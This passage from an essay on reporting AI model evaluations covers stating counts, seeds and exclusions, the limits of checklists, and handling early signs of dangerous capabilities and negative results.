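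| Seeds | One training run per size, one attempt per question |
| Exclusions | None |
| Claim | None of the four; an exploratory result at one size |

Results should include the number of correct answers and the number of questions, because a percentage alone doesn't show how long the test was. A score of 34% could mean 34 out of 100 or 17 out of 50. On a four-choice test, someone guessing at random would get at least 34 out of 100 only 2.8% of the time, but at least 17 out of 50 about 10% of the time.

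A report should give the results of any excluded run as well as the reason for excluding it. Suppose the laboratory had trained a second 2B model, dropped it because its training loss spiked, and found that it got 26 questions right. The statement "We excluded one unstable run" would be true, but it would leave out the best available evidence that the peak was an accident.

In the last line, the laboratory must state which of the four claims about scale it is making, if any. "Holds across scale" would not be an acceptable entry. If the laboratory can add one thing, it should publish which questions each model got right, so that others can run paired tests and try different corrections.

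### Three sentences rewritten

When one model size scores higher than the rest, a laboratory should report the scores, the significance test and the number of models trained per size, so that another team knows what to check. For example, it could write, "Our 2B model got 34 of 100 four-choice questions right, and the other five sizes got between 21 and 28. The six scores do not differ significantly (p = 0.34), and we trained one model per size, so we are retesting before making any claim about size." These results would not support the claim that "logical reasoning emerges at 2 billion parameters."

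The laboratory's evidence for the slow climb supports a report that states the trend and the forecast separately: "From 0.5B to 16B, scores rose from 22 to 34 out of 100. The odds of a right answer rose by about 13% with each doubling in size (95% interval 1% to 25%, not counting differences between training runs). If the trend continues, a 32B model in this family will score about 36% (28% to 46%)." The evidence does not support the broader claim, "Reasoning improves reliably with scale and will reach 36% at 32B."

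Negative results need the same care. Suppose the 8B model fails 50 different hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, and the laboratory writes, "The 8B model cannot hack." A better version is: "The 8B model failed all 50 tasks. With the prompts and tools we used, its success rate on tasks like these is probably below 5.8%. We did not test repeated attempts or further training."

### Cost

Most of the minimum report takes almost no extra work, because the laboratory already has the counts, the invalid answers and the list of models it tested. It has to state the number of seeds, but it doesn't have to train more than one model per size. If it used only one seed, it can still publish the result as long as it doesn't claim that the result holds for models of that size in general. A full grid of 120 results fits in an appendix.

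If a laboratory publishes answers to individual questions, developers may train on them and ruin the test. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. A laboratory can avoid this problem by numbering the questions and publishing only whether each model got each one right.

Reuel and colleagues object to checklists completed by hand, which duplicate work and have seen little uptake. Their software fills in what it can from existing records. This would work well for counts and settings, but a program can't recover a training run the laboratory never mentioned.

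### Ticking boxes

A laboratory could also fill in the report without thinking. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) examines 10,405 responses to a checklist that four language technology conferences required in 2020 and 2021. Authors marked whether their papers included details such as the number of parameters, summary statistics and a link to the code.

The checklist may have helped. Authors claimed to report 8 of 10 comparable items more often than a manual check had found them in 50 papers from 2018. But this compares authors' claims with verified reporting, so it probably exaggerates the improvement. Rates also hardly changed over the year the data cover.

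Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were generally more likely to be accepted. The exception was the roughly 6% of submissions with "yes" for every item, whose acceptance rates were 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors were clicking through the form. At another conference, 38.8% of authors said they had supplied code, but reviewers could confirm it for only 27.7%. Still, 77% of reviewers found the checklist at least somewhat useful.

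They recommend making the responses public so that readers can hold authors to them. Asking for numbers would also help, because an author can tick "we report uncertainty" without looking at the result but must at least look it up to write "34 of 100, one seed." The number can still be wrong, as DeepMind's interval was, but readers can check it.

### Early warnings

The most serious objection is that strict standards could hide the first signs of a dangerous ability. If one mid-sized model unexpectedly succeeds at a step towards building a weapon, a safety team shouldn't wait for five more training runs before telling anyone. The NIST draft, as quoted by Princeton University's researchers, notes that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", which an average over seeds would hide.

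The minimum report limits only what a laboratory can claim. The team can still report the success on the same day and call it exploratory. It can also restrict the 2B model that has the ability without knowing whether other 2B models would have it.

The standard for investigating a result should be much lower than the standard for announcing a finding. Suppose a safety team gives 20 four-choice questions to each of the 120 combinations of size and task, then retests every model that gets at least 7 right, using 100 new questions. A model with 40% accuracy would pass both tests about 70% of the time, compared with only 2% if the team used the first test alone with a Bonferroni correction. If every model were guessing, about 26 of the 120 combinations would be retested and about one would pass. Those retests would roughly double the total number of questions, which is a small burden if the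 ability is dangerous.

Careless reporting can also hide a danger by making a model's failure look like proof of safety. The International Network warns that evaluators can underestimate a model if they don't work to bring out its abilities, for example by improving the prompts. A report of zero successes should therefore state how many attempts the team made, what help it gave the model, and the highest success rate consistent with that result.
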